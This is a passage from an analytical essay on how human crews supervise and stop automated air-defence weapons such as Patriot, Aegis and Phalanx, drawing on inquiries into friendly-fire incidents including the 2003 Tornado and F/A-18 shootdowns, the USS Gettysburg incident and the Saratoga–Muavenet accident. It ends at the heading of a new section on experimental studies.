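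US crews normally require an operator's permission to fire in peacetime, according to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving Navy commander. They also have a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the vertical launchers. Requiring permission does not guarantee a correct shot. The captain of the Aegis ship *Vincennes* turned the firing key himself when it mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

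Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that navies use against missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. In automatic mode it works through the following cycle:

1. A search radar sweeps the area around the ship.
2. The computer works out each contact's speed and course, and whether it could hit the ship.
3. A tracking radar follows the most threatening contact while the gun turns towards it.
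4. The gun opens fire when the target is about a mile away. The radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer corrects the aim.
5. The gun stops when the target no longer meets the criteria, and the search resumes.

No step in the cycle checks whether the contact is friendly. Phalanx does not use IFF, so its crew has to make sure that nothing friendly approaches the ship the way a missile would. The older guns fire about 50 rounds a second, so if an operator takes two seconds to notice a mistake and press the hold-fire control, the gun fires about 100 more rounds.

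| System | If the operator does nothing | How the operator can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | It does not fire | Refuse authorisation, or abort the missile in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | It fires at a track that meets the criteria | Halt the engagement, or abort the missile in flight |
| Aegis | It follows the rule the crew set for that kind of track | Switch off the rule, halt the engagement, or disable the launchers |
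| Phalanx, automatic | It fires when the target comes into range | Press hold fire, which does not affect rounds in the air |

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of a returning pair and had just begun its descent when it was hit at nearly 18,000 feet.

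The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, says Patriot's role in the war was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The battery's crew could fire on the Tornado only because their computer had labelled it an anti-radiation missile.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, attributes the aircraft's misclassification as an anti-radiation missile partly to very broad criteria. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria may, however, catch a missile that nobody knew the enemy had bought.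 The board also found that the rules of engagement were too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft misclassified in this way.

An encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the label. The battery challenged the Tornado and got no answer. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The airmen had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

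The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, having the codes would not have saved this aircraft.

The crew had little other information to check the label against. They could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery, and the board thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had seen the wider air picture. Airspace planners contributed to the problem by writing the return routes without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

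The crew launched the missile themselves, and could have decided against it in the minute they had. The British summary does not include the mode setting. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic", but the automated step that mattered most here was the classification. If a crew accepts every classification and fires, semi-automatic mode protects aircraft no better than automatic mode.

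The two governments stressed different causes. Officials at US Central Command said the failed transponder had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Their investigators found no negligence and disciplined nobody. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the battery, its software or its rules. The British list is the better explanation, because transponders will sometimes fail and a well-designed defence would not kill the crew whenever one does.

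### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch unless someone returned a launcher to ready. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, an order to ready a launcher while a hostile track was on the screen was now an order to fire.

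On 2 April, according to Hawley, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot under pressure that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. Its missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

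Hawley says that electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and that the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, found White's aircraft instead. In the earlier *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* likewise reported that investigators found two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. The difference affects the remedy, because better IFF might have saved White if Patriot had misclassified his aircraft. But if the track was false, there was nothing at that position to answer a challenge, even if his transponder was working perfectly.

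The last chance to stop the shot came during the missile's flight. An Army board decided there had been enough evidence by then to terminate the engagement and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. An operator can only abort a missile if something makes him doubt the target before impact, and a director who had not meant to fire would first have had to work out why a missile was in the air.

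NBC News also reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but Hawley says the crews did what they had been trained to do. Both could be true if the training departed from the written procedure. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because the published summary did not name the procedure. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military took more than 20 months to release even this summary.

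Bode and Watts describe a third incident, on 25 March, in which a Patriot battery locked its radar on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired at the battery and hit it. The Defense Science Board says the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site.

### Why the crews trusted the machine

In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's laboratory spent months reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

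Hawley traces the problem to what he calls undisciplined automation, years before the war. Patriot's designers automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, with little thought about what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Field tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, and the developers did not fully fix this. Crews were supposed to catch the computer's mistakes, but their training and procedures did not cover these misclassifications.

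In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no friendly losses, which left the Army confident. It then reduced its crews' training and experience and encouraged them to trust the system. Their training consisted largely of drills. They became quick at the routine steps, and the Army took this as proof that they were ready for combat.

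So when Patriot was wrong in 2003, its crews had no good basis for seeing that it was wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its mode switch says. (Laboratory research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, points the same way.)

Patriot crews could not easily have learned from experience to trust the system less, because errors were rare for any one crew. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 Patriot fire units. The Defense Science Board estimates that the batteries therefore had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If there were 2 million, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful shot, the expected number of wrongful shots would be two, and the chance of at least one would be about 86%. Yet most crews would see none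 during the war and would reasonably conclude that the system was reliable.

This is also why Patriot's record looks different depending on what one counts. Two of its 11 American engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% per engagement but about 1 in 20,000 per sortie. The rate per engagement is more relevant to a crew about to fire, though pilots might find the rate per sortie reassuring.

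Hawley is especially credible because he warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper. Years later, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". But his diagnosis fits the F/A-18 case better than the Tornado case. A director who knew the system thoroughly would probably not have given the order in the F/A-18 case. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a threatening symbol, no transponder reply and no picture from other units. Experts might have noticed that the "missile" was descending towards a friendly base, but they too would have had to guess what it was.

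### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, first responded by taking away the batteries' authority to shoot even in self-defence. Crews had to get specific authorisation for each shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that, so the decision more or less took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. If the Iraqis had fired another salvo, the rule might have kept crews from intercepting it in time.

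The Army later replaced the standby trick with a better method, a setting called Weapon Safe (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). In this setting, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement, but the crew does not have to put the launchers on standby. This again separated preparing to fire from agreeing to fire, so an order to prepare could no longer cause an accidental launch.

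Other changes aimed at the operators' judgement. The Army added oversight to the chain of people who approve a shot. Instructors began to use scenarios like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. The British inquiry recommended closer coordination of airspace, and the RAF commander who reviewed it wanted every aircraft's IFF checked after take-off and a cockpit warning for all types of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors and wanted Mode IV IFF repaired. It was puzzled that nobody had already fixed a system that had performed badly in many exercises.

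Hawley did not think the changes went far enough. He thought the most important gain was the Army's acceptance that Patriot could be wrong. But by 2017 the Army had not lengthened training by much, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. His team had tested a course built on deliberate practice with difficult cases, with good results. Units then acquired the training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method. The Pentagon's head of weapons testing found that Patriot demanded expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard". In tests of new software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script.

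That assessment is nine years old, and the Army may have improved since. Weapon Safe is the most dependable of the fixes because it prevents an unintended launch without relying on training. But it can't ensure that the operator's decision to fire is well informed. A crew that believes the system's mistaken label for a target will still fire, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado apparently did.

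### Three Phalanx accidents

Phalanx has hit the wrong thing while working more or less as designed. Two of the three best-known cases happened during exercises, when the crews had no need to hurry.

On 10 October 1989, off the American east coast, the cargo ship USS *El Paso* was practising with its Phalanx against a target drone. The gun hit the drone, but the falling wreckage still met the criteria for a threat, so the gun fired again. The amphibious assault ship USS *Iwo Jima* was now in the line of fire, and rounds struck its bridge, killing an officer and wounding a sailor.

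*El Paso*'s gun crew could have pressed hold fire once they had seen the drone break up, which gave them perhaps a few seconds. The people who planned the exercise had far longer. They could have kept *Iwo Jima* out of the area behind the target, or blocked the gun from firing in its direction. The rounds can kill well beyond the mile or so at which the gun is effective. (For the land-based version of Phalanx, the US Army chose ammunition that destroys itself in the air, because misses would otherwise fall on the people it was defending.)

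The second case happened in combat on 25 February 1991, as an Iraqi Silkworm antiship missile headed for a group of ships off Kuwait that included the battleship USS *Missouri*. *Missouri* launched chaff, metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. The frigate USS *Jarrett*, a few miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. By the usual account, the Phalanx's radar picked up the chaff as a target and the gun fired a short burst. Four rounds hit *Missouri*, but nobody was seriously hurt. The British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down the Silkworm with a missile.

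The burst ended too quickly for anyone to stop it, but *Jarrett*'s officers could have prevented it by taking the gun out of automatic mode or blocking the sector that contained *Missouri*. With a real missile in the air, though, they had good reason to want the gun ready, and the gun can't defend a blocked sector. The ships could have agreed earlier on who would launch chaff and which guns would be in automatic mode at the time.

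On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* when the ship's Phalanx gun fired on the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected and survived. The investigation reportedly concluded that the officer in charge of the gun had ordered it to fire before the A-6 had left the area the gun could reach.

That officer could have prevented the accident by waiting. The towed target posed no threat, so he could have taken as long as he needed to confirm that the aircraft was clear. He gave permission to fire, but the gun's radar and computer determined what the rounds would hit. Once firing began, he could have pressed hold fire, though probably not before the first rounds reached the A-6.

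### What automatic modes have intercepted

All this has to be weighed against what these weapons have stopped. In 2003 Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that Patriot units left six more missiles alone because of where they were predicted to land. A defence that automates much of its work can evidently still hold fire when its criteria include a reason to.

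*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports the view of Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, that Patriot's results against Iraqi missiles were less impressive than they looked. Iraq fired slower missiles than the Scuds of 1991, and Patriot did not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board partly disagreed, because the missiles' short range made the job harder, as did the wish to intercept them high up in case they carried chemicals. Patriot's success against Scuds in 1991, which greatly helped the reputation of automatic mode, is also disputed. Critics such as the scientist Theodore Postol argued that Patriot had mostly missed.

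Phalanx has less combat experience against missiles, but it shot down the one that came within a mile of USS *Gravely* in January 2024. The missile was about five seconds from impact, so a crew could hardly have shot it down manually. USS *Stark* also had a Phalanx, but it was not in automatic mode when two Exocets hit the ship in 1987. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, because the missiles came from ahead and the superstructure probably blocked the gun at the stern. Even so, it would have given the crew a defence that did not depend on their noticing the attack.

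Montgomery argues that policymakers who insist on human judgement rely on outdated assumptions about how much time there is. She imagines a US destroyer near a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea, with its weapons set, as usual, to require an operator's permission to fire. The crew get less than five seconds' warning of supersonic missiles and lose the ship. The scenario is fictional, but its timing is close to the six seconds in the earlier example of a fast sea-skimming missile. It also shows how serious a mistake could be, because Montgomery notes that an accidental launch there could look to China like an attack.

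Hawley doesn't oppose automatic modes either. He thinks they are clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together, and he warns that operators who trust the machine too little can slow it down and let attackers through.

Automatic mode adds only the intercepts that the same weapon would have missed in a mode that requires consent. In 2003 Patriot made nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, an average of one every three or four days. Some probably came close together, but this rate is far below that of a raid that overwhelms the operators. A soldier already watching the screen can press a consent button in a second or two, whereas a request to another headquarters may take longer than the missile does to arrive. Requiring consent at the console, as Weapon Safe does, would therefore probably have made little difference to the defence against most of those missiles.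 It might also have saved White, because the director who ordered the launchers to ready had not yet decided to fire.

Phalanx is different because waiting for someone to press a consent button would use up much of the little time it has to respond. A captain who expects sea-skimming missiles should leave it in automatic mode and focus on keeping friendly ships and aircraft out of its way. In an exercise, there is no reason to accept the risk of automatic mode until the range is clear. For Patriot and Aegis, commanders can make consent the default and switch to automatic only for the directions and hours in which they expect a raid, but this requires them to see the raid coming. In Montgomery's scenario, the crew would have had to switch modes before the missiles appeared, while the ship was still officially at peace.

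## Getting a hold-fire order to the weapon in time

When a crew believe a wrong label, someone else has to tell them to stop. That person may be on another ship, and the order has to get through seven steps before it has any effect:

| Step | What delays or breaks it |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the error | A fault hides the evidence, or nobody is looking at it |
| They believe it | Everyone around them seems sure of the target |
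| They have the authority to stop the shot, or can reach someone who has | The person who notices is junior, or is not part of the firing chain |
| They speak | They want to be certain first, or assume that someone else has spoken |
| The crew hear it | The crew are on another radio circuit, or several people are talking at once |
| The crew understand it | The words mean something else to them, or do not say which target |
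| The weapon responds | The missile has left and cannot take instructions |

If each of the seven steps has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the order succeeds about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Perfecting one step raises this to 53%. Removing steps helps more. An operator with a hold-fire button at their own console only has to notice the error, believe it and press the button. Assuming the weapon responds, this succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9³).

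### The *Gettysburg* shootdown

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit it. The second missile narrowly missed the other jet. *Gettysburg*'s crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, Marine Corps Times reported from the Navy's investigation, which the Navy released in redacted form a year later.

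The crew of *Gettysburg*, which was in charge of the carrier strike group's air defence, thought the jets were antiship cruise missiles. They had some reason to expect missiles, because the group had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, a US official told The War Zone (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

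The ship's equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16, the radio network over which US ships and aircraft automatically share their positions and identities, had got worse and went down for about three hours that evening. It came back more than two hours before the shots, but the ship still had trouble receiving the position reports that aircraft send about themselves. The IFF system also failed intermittently. It could show old replies or fail to show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode IV, according to the investigation as quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

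The people on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new team had just taken over in the combat information center, and nobody had properly reported the equipment failures up the chain of command.

This made a missing reply look far more significant than it was. Suppose 1 unknown contact in 10 is a missile, missiles never reply, and a working IFF system misses replies from only 2% of friends. A silent contact then has an 85% chance of being a missile. If a faulty system misses replies from half of friends, the chance is only 18%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the watch could interpret it correctly only if someone had told them about the fault.

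Several other things went wrong at the same time. *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar on the E-2D early-warning aircraft overhead was also malfunctioning, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The watch thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

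They might have known better if they had worked with the carrier more. *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days. The cruiser's officers had not helped plan the attack on Yemen, and several of the watch did not understand when or how the jets would return. The captain was surprised to hear that commanders had switched some strike jets to air defence, and called his superiors to say he was concerned.

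### Which shots an order could have prevented

*Gettysburg* fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT, just before 2:30 a.m. in the Red Sea. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on a contact the group had labelled a cruise missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, who ran the fight for the admiral, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

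In the earlier example, noticing an error, deciding, sending the order and acting on it took 14 seconds in total. Suppose that *Gettysburg* fired its missiles exactly a minute apart. An order would have prevented the second launch if the first sign of the mistake had appeared within 46 seconds of the first launch. Even if the process had taken three times as long, or 42 seconds, it would have prevented the second launch if the sign had appeared within 18 seconds.

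The first missile was much harder to stop after launch. The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* (2024) reports that a source told Fox News the first jet was about 10 miles from the carrier. If the jet was also 10 nautical miles from *Gettysburg*, a missile averaging 900 metres per second would have reached it in about 20 seconds, so somebody would have had to notice the mistake within 6 seconds of launch. That also assumes the crew could recall the missile at all.

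| Aircraft | Could an order have prevented the launch? | Could an order have recalled the missile? |
|---|---|---|
| First jet, hit | Only if someone had objected before 23:25 | Only if someone had noticed within about 6 seconds |
| Second jet, missed | Yes, if someone had reacted promptly to the first launch | Possibly, with seconds to spare |
| Third jet, not fired on | Yes | There was no missile to recall |

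The radio call may have come too late for the second launch as well. Published accounts do not name the speaker or give the exact time of the call. The pilot of the first jet later said he ejected without announcing it on the radio. Business Insider reported that the second crew made several mayday calls. If that crew also said "Stop shooting at us", the second missile was already in flight.

However, the investigators, who had the full timeline, concluded that the admiral should have intervened to stop the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). That implies there was time to intervene. An order that arrived after five minutes could have helped only the third jet.

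The investigation also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the whole incident. That incident includes the first shot, so some of the information must have been available before anyone fired. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three cruisers of the same kind, described what some of it may have been. He wrote that one operator on *Gettysburg* had received a correct encrypted reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, and that another had recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the ship's computer system.

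Eyer wrote months before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so his details may be wrong. The findings do support his general point, since they describe several pieces of information that should have shown that the jets were friendly. If he is right about the button, the operator could have worked around the fault by saying it aloud.

### Why nobody stopped the second shot

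A lawyer noticed the friendly symbols, but ordering ships to stop firing was the battle watch captain's job. The strike group used command by negation, so *Gettysburg* could keep firing unless its superiors told it to stop, and the watch captain had to act quickly on incomplete information.

An officer who is unsure also has reason to hesitate before ordering the weapon to hold fire. A missile that hits a warship may kill dozens of people, while a Super Hornet carries two. If letting a missile through would cause 37 deaths, as on *Stark*, then under the earlier formula firing is the better choice whenever the chance that the contact is a missile exceeds 2/39, or about 5%. A vague worry about the contact would therefore not have justified stopping the shot.

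The radio call "Stop shooting at us" should have been enough, because a cruise missile cannot make one, but it did not identify the caller. An officer who heard it still had to work out which ship was shooting and at which contact. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident. Anyone who hears it knows what kind of mistake to look for, and the speaker can use it without being certain. According to Marine Corps Times, commanders understood the situation too late for the word to help the first jet.

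The watch captain could also have ordered *Gettysburg* to stop engaging only the contacts approaching the carrier, rather than to cease fire entirely in the middle of an attack. The cruiser would still have been free to shoot at anything else. Commanders could make such an order easier by agreeing beforehand that any report of friendly fire automatically suspends shots at aircraft in the landing pattern until someone has checked those aircraft. However, a real missile could come in by the same route during the check.

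The investigation describes calls to cease fire that the crew ignored or did not hear. Eyer was told that at least one person on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but that she was not persistent or forceful enough to be noticed over the other traffic.

Repeating a call is a quick way to overcome noise. If each call has a 40% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three does is 78% (1 − 0.6³), and three 4-second calls take only 12 seconds. But if the crew are listening to another circuit, or have heard the call and decided to ignore it, repeating it on the same circuit may not help. The public version of the investigation does not make clear how many calls the crew ignored and how many they never heard.

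The Navy blames much of this on a lack of "forceful backup", its term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. This is plausible, but may put too much weight on individual courage. An operator who thinks the IFF works and that all the jets have landed would not see a mistake to report. The person on the carrier who knew otherwise would have found it easier to insist if she and the cruiser's watch had practised together for more than two days.

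The investigators blamed *Gettysburg*'s captain most, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that his team could not help him regain an accurate picture of the situation. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that people throughout the chain of command shared some of the blame because they missed warning signs, kept concerns to themselves and relied too heavily on the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the report, wrote that he too had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

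### Calling back a weapon in flight

Some missiles that can receive instructions in flight have a command destruct function, which lets the crew blow them up by sending a signal.

In a test on 22 June 2017, a sailor used this function by mistake. The destroyer USS *John Paul Jones* had launched an experimental SM-3 Block IIA interceptor at a practice ballistic missile. The sailor, who managed the ship's data links, then identified the target as friendly, which triggered the interceptor's self-destruct, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017). This took one button press, according to The War Zone's *Report Says Missile Defense Test Failed Because Sailor Pushed The Wrong Button*.

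Linking recall to the "friendly" label makes it very fast, because correcting the label also stops the missile without a separate order. But a mistaken "friendly" label then destroys an interceptor that the ship needs, and the ship might not have time to launch another.

Other missiles need the ship's radar to find the target. In the last part of the flight, most versions of the SM-2, the type that *Gettysburg* fired, home in on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target. If the crew turn that radar away or switch it off, the missile has nothing to follow but keeps flying on roughly the same course. A missile that is already close may still hit, and one that misses has to come down somewhere. Missiles with their own radar, such as the newer SM-6, can carry on without the ship's once they have locked on to a target.

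A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until its operator finds a target. Some models let the operator break off the attack during the final dive and send the drone back to circling, which manufacturers call a wave-off. The operator watching through the drone's camera can often both notice a mistake and stop the attack, which removes several of the seven steps. But a drone diving at 45 metres per second covers its last 450 metres in 10 seconds, and noticing and deciding take 8 of those seconds in the earlier example. Jamming can also cut the link, and what the drone does then depends on how its designers programmed it.

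Nobody can recall an ordinary shell or a fire-and-forget missile once it has been fired, however long it flies. An artillery shell may be in the air for most of a minute, probably longer than the missile that hit the Super Hornet was.

### Why the second missile missed

Accounts of the second missile differ. On 24 December 2024, two days after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether *Gettysburg* had switched off the missile's guidance. A year later, after the Navy released its investigation, The Washington Times wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact". Business Insider credited the aircrew with outmanoeuvring it.

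The crew's own description is the most detailed. They saw the missile correct its course towards them and lit their afterburners to speed up. The pilot told the weapon systems officer to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one to two plane lengths behind them, shaking the jet, before exploding in the water. (A Super Hornet is about 60 feet long, so this fits the 100 feet that The Aviationist gives as the miss distance.)

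The crew of *Gettysburg* very probably did not send a destruct command, because the missile would have blown up in the air. "Deactivated" may be a loose description of the motor burning out. Burnout is normal, since these missiles coast for much of their flight, and it does not explain a miss by itself. But a coasting missile loses speed whenever it turns, and an accelerating jet makes it turn more.

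Switching off the guidance could also explain what the crew saw. A missile that stopped receiving radar reflections would have kept heading for the jet's predicted position, which the jet would already have passed if it had accelerated. The crew could not have told from the cockpit whether the guidance had been switched off.

Still, there is no mention in the published findings of anyone on *Gettysburg* recalling the missile, and the Navy would have had good reason to include it. The pilot's acceleration and some luck most likely saved the second jet, so it would be a mistake to count this as a successful hold-fire order.

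### An exercise that the launcher crew took for combat

The difficulty on *Gettysburg* was getting a message to the crew at all. In 1992, the crew on the American carrier USS *Saratoga* received the messages but understood them differently from the officers who sent them.

Shortly after midnight on 2 October, during a NATO exercise in the Aegean Sea, *Saratoga* fired two Sea Sparrow missiles at the Turkish ship *Muavenet*, about three miles away. The missiles hit the bridge, killing five people, including the captain, and seriously injuring 13. The US Navy's Naval Safety Command has published a timeline based on the court of inquiry:

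| Local time | In the carrier's combat centre | In the missile launcher's control room |
|---|---|---|
| Just after 23:30 | Officers want to practise an attack on three ships that are playing the enemy | Two sailors wake up to an order to man the launcher |
| 23:45 | An operator sits down at the targeting console, but it has no headset | A lieutenant telephones and tells the sailors to start tracking ships |
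| 23:54 | The targeting operator passes on the order to "arm and tune" | A sailor asks, "Is this the real thing?" and hears that it is |
| 00:00 | | The firing operator assigns seven missiles |
| 00:03 | The tactical action officer gives the order to take the target | The firing operator prepares a salvo of two |
| 00:04:41 | | The first missile leaves, and the second follows two seconds later |

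When the targeting operator reported the launch, the tactical action officer replied, "What do you mean, birds away?!" and insisted that it was all an exercise.

The phrase "arm and tune" was the main source of the misunderstanding. The sailors had learned that people gave this order only when they meant to fire, but neither the tactical action officer nor the ship's weapons coordinator knew that. When the targeting operator asked for permission to arm and tune, the officers granted it as a step in a drill, and the operator took their permission as proof that the attack was real. In 2003, a Patriot crew similarly misread an order to ready their launchers.

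The sailor in the launcher's control room was careful enough to ask, but he could speak only to the targeting operator, who answered from his own mistaken belief without checking with the officers nearby. Everyone at the launcher depended on one man, who had joined the exercise without a briefing, to relay messages between two separate circuits.

The sailor asked the question more than ten minutes before the launch, which left the tactical action officer plenty of time to correct the misunderstanding with a single sentence, but nobody realized there was one. The officers never used the word "exercise" in their orders to the targeting operator, presumably because they thought that was obvious. The sailors could also hear jets taking off from the deck, which made the attack sound more real.

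The missiles reached *Muavenet* 17 seconds after launch. If everyone had needed the 14 seconds in the earlier example, 3 seconds would have been left. The tactical action officer spent some of the 17 seconds in disbelief, and any order would have had to go back through the same relay. The Sea Sparrow has a self-destruct feature meant to protect friendly ships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Probe Points to Human Error* (1992), but it did not save *Muavenet*.

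*Saratoga*'s crew had caused a similar accident five years earlier, during the 1987 exercise in the same series. We Are The Mighty's *A Navy F-14 Tomcat once shot down an Air Force RF-4C Phantom* recounts that the carrier's controllers gave a fighter pilot the exercise command to engage, "Red and free on your contact". He fired a real missile at a US Air Force reconnaissance jet, whose two crew members survived. The Navy called his act "deliberate" and "illogical", so the wording of the command may have mattered less in this case. But the Naval Safety Command lists assumptions and a lack of formal communication among the main causes of the shootdown.

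### What the Navy changed

The Navy first responded to the *Muavenet* accident by making another launch physically impossible on most ships. It ordered crews to remove components that the Sea Sparrow needed for firing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NAVY RESTRICTS MISSILE SYSTEM* (1992). The order affected dozens of ships that relied on the missile for self-defense, though commanders could waive it where they needed the protection. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Halts Missile Use in Wake of Turkish Deaths* reported that commanders would probably waive it for *Saratoga* itself if the ship went to the Adriatic. Removing parts is the surest way to prevent a launch, but few commanders could accept being without the missile for long.

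The court of inquiry proposed that crews repeat orders back, learn one set of terms for real firing and another for drills, and use a checklist for exercises without live firing. It also recommended equipment that would give officers in the combat centre "command by negation" over the ship's self-defence weapons, so that they could stop a launch themselves.

Repeating the order back would not have been enough, because the sailors could have repeated "arm and tune" perfectly and still misunderstood it. The checklist looks more reliable. Before the launch, a sailor had to set switches on the launcher to "arm" and turn its plugs to "operate". A checklist that kept both on "safe" during drills would have prevented the launch however the sailors understood the order.

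The Naval Safety Command says the Navy has since upgraded the hardware and introduced standard checklists and terms. It also says that people on today's ships still relay orders between separate circuits, and that the same problems still cause near misses.

After the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system. Officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem had affected ships across the surface fleet, not just *Gettysburg*, and that they had worked with contractors to fix the software. They said they were still working through the wider backlog of faults. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, and Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

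The software repairs mainly help people notice an error, because a ship that displays a jet's reply is much less likely to label the jet a missile. Training may make people quicker to speak and to listen. It is less clear what has changed for a battle watch captain who hears that something is wrong and must decide within seconds. A senior official told Breaking Defense that he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that could happen.

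Outsiders cannot check much of this because the Navy redacted the *Gettysburg* report more heavily than the other three it released on the strike group's accidents. The redactions cover many of the conclusions, the names of the people responsible, and any punishments. Marine Corps Times reported that the Navy relieved *Gettysburg*'s captain in January 2025, while The Washington Times reported that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not show whether the Navy fired him.

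A senior official defended the secrecy, saying he felt no obligation "to publish those results to the world". The Navy has fair reasons to keep punishments and details of how Aegis can fail secret. But it could publish a second-by-second timeline, with names removed, to show other crews how long they have to object. It could also explain why *Gettysburg* did not fire on the third jet. If someone in the combat information center stopped that shot, other crews would benefit from knowing what that person saw and said.

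## How well people supervise and stop a fast weapon

Experiments can test whether people perform better when they are more rested or have a better display, while an inquiry can only reconstruct what a crew did. The main weakness of experiments is that the participants are not under attack, and most have been students or other civilians.

### Following a machine that is wrong

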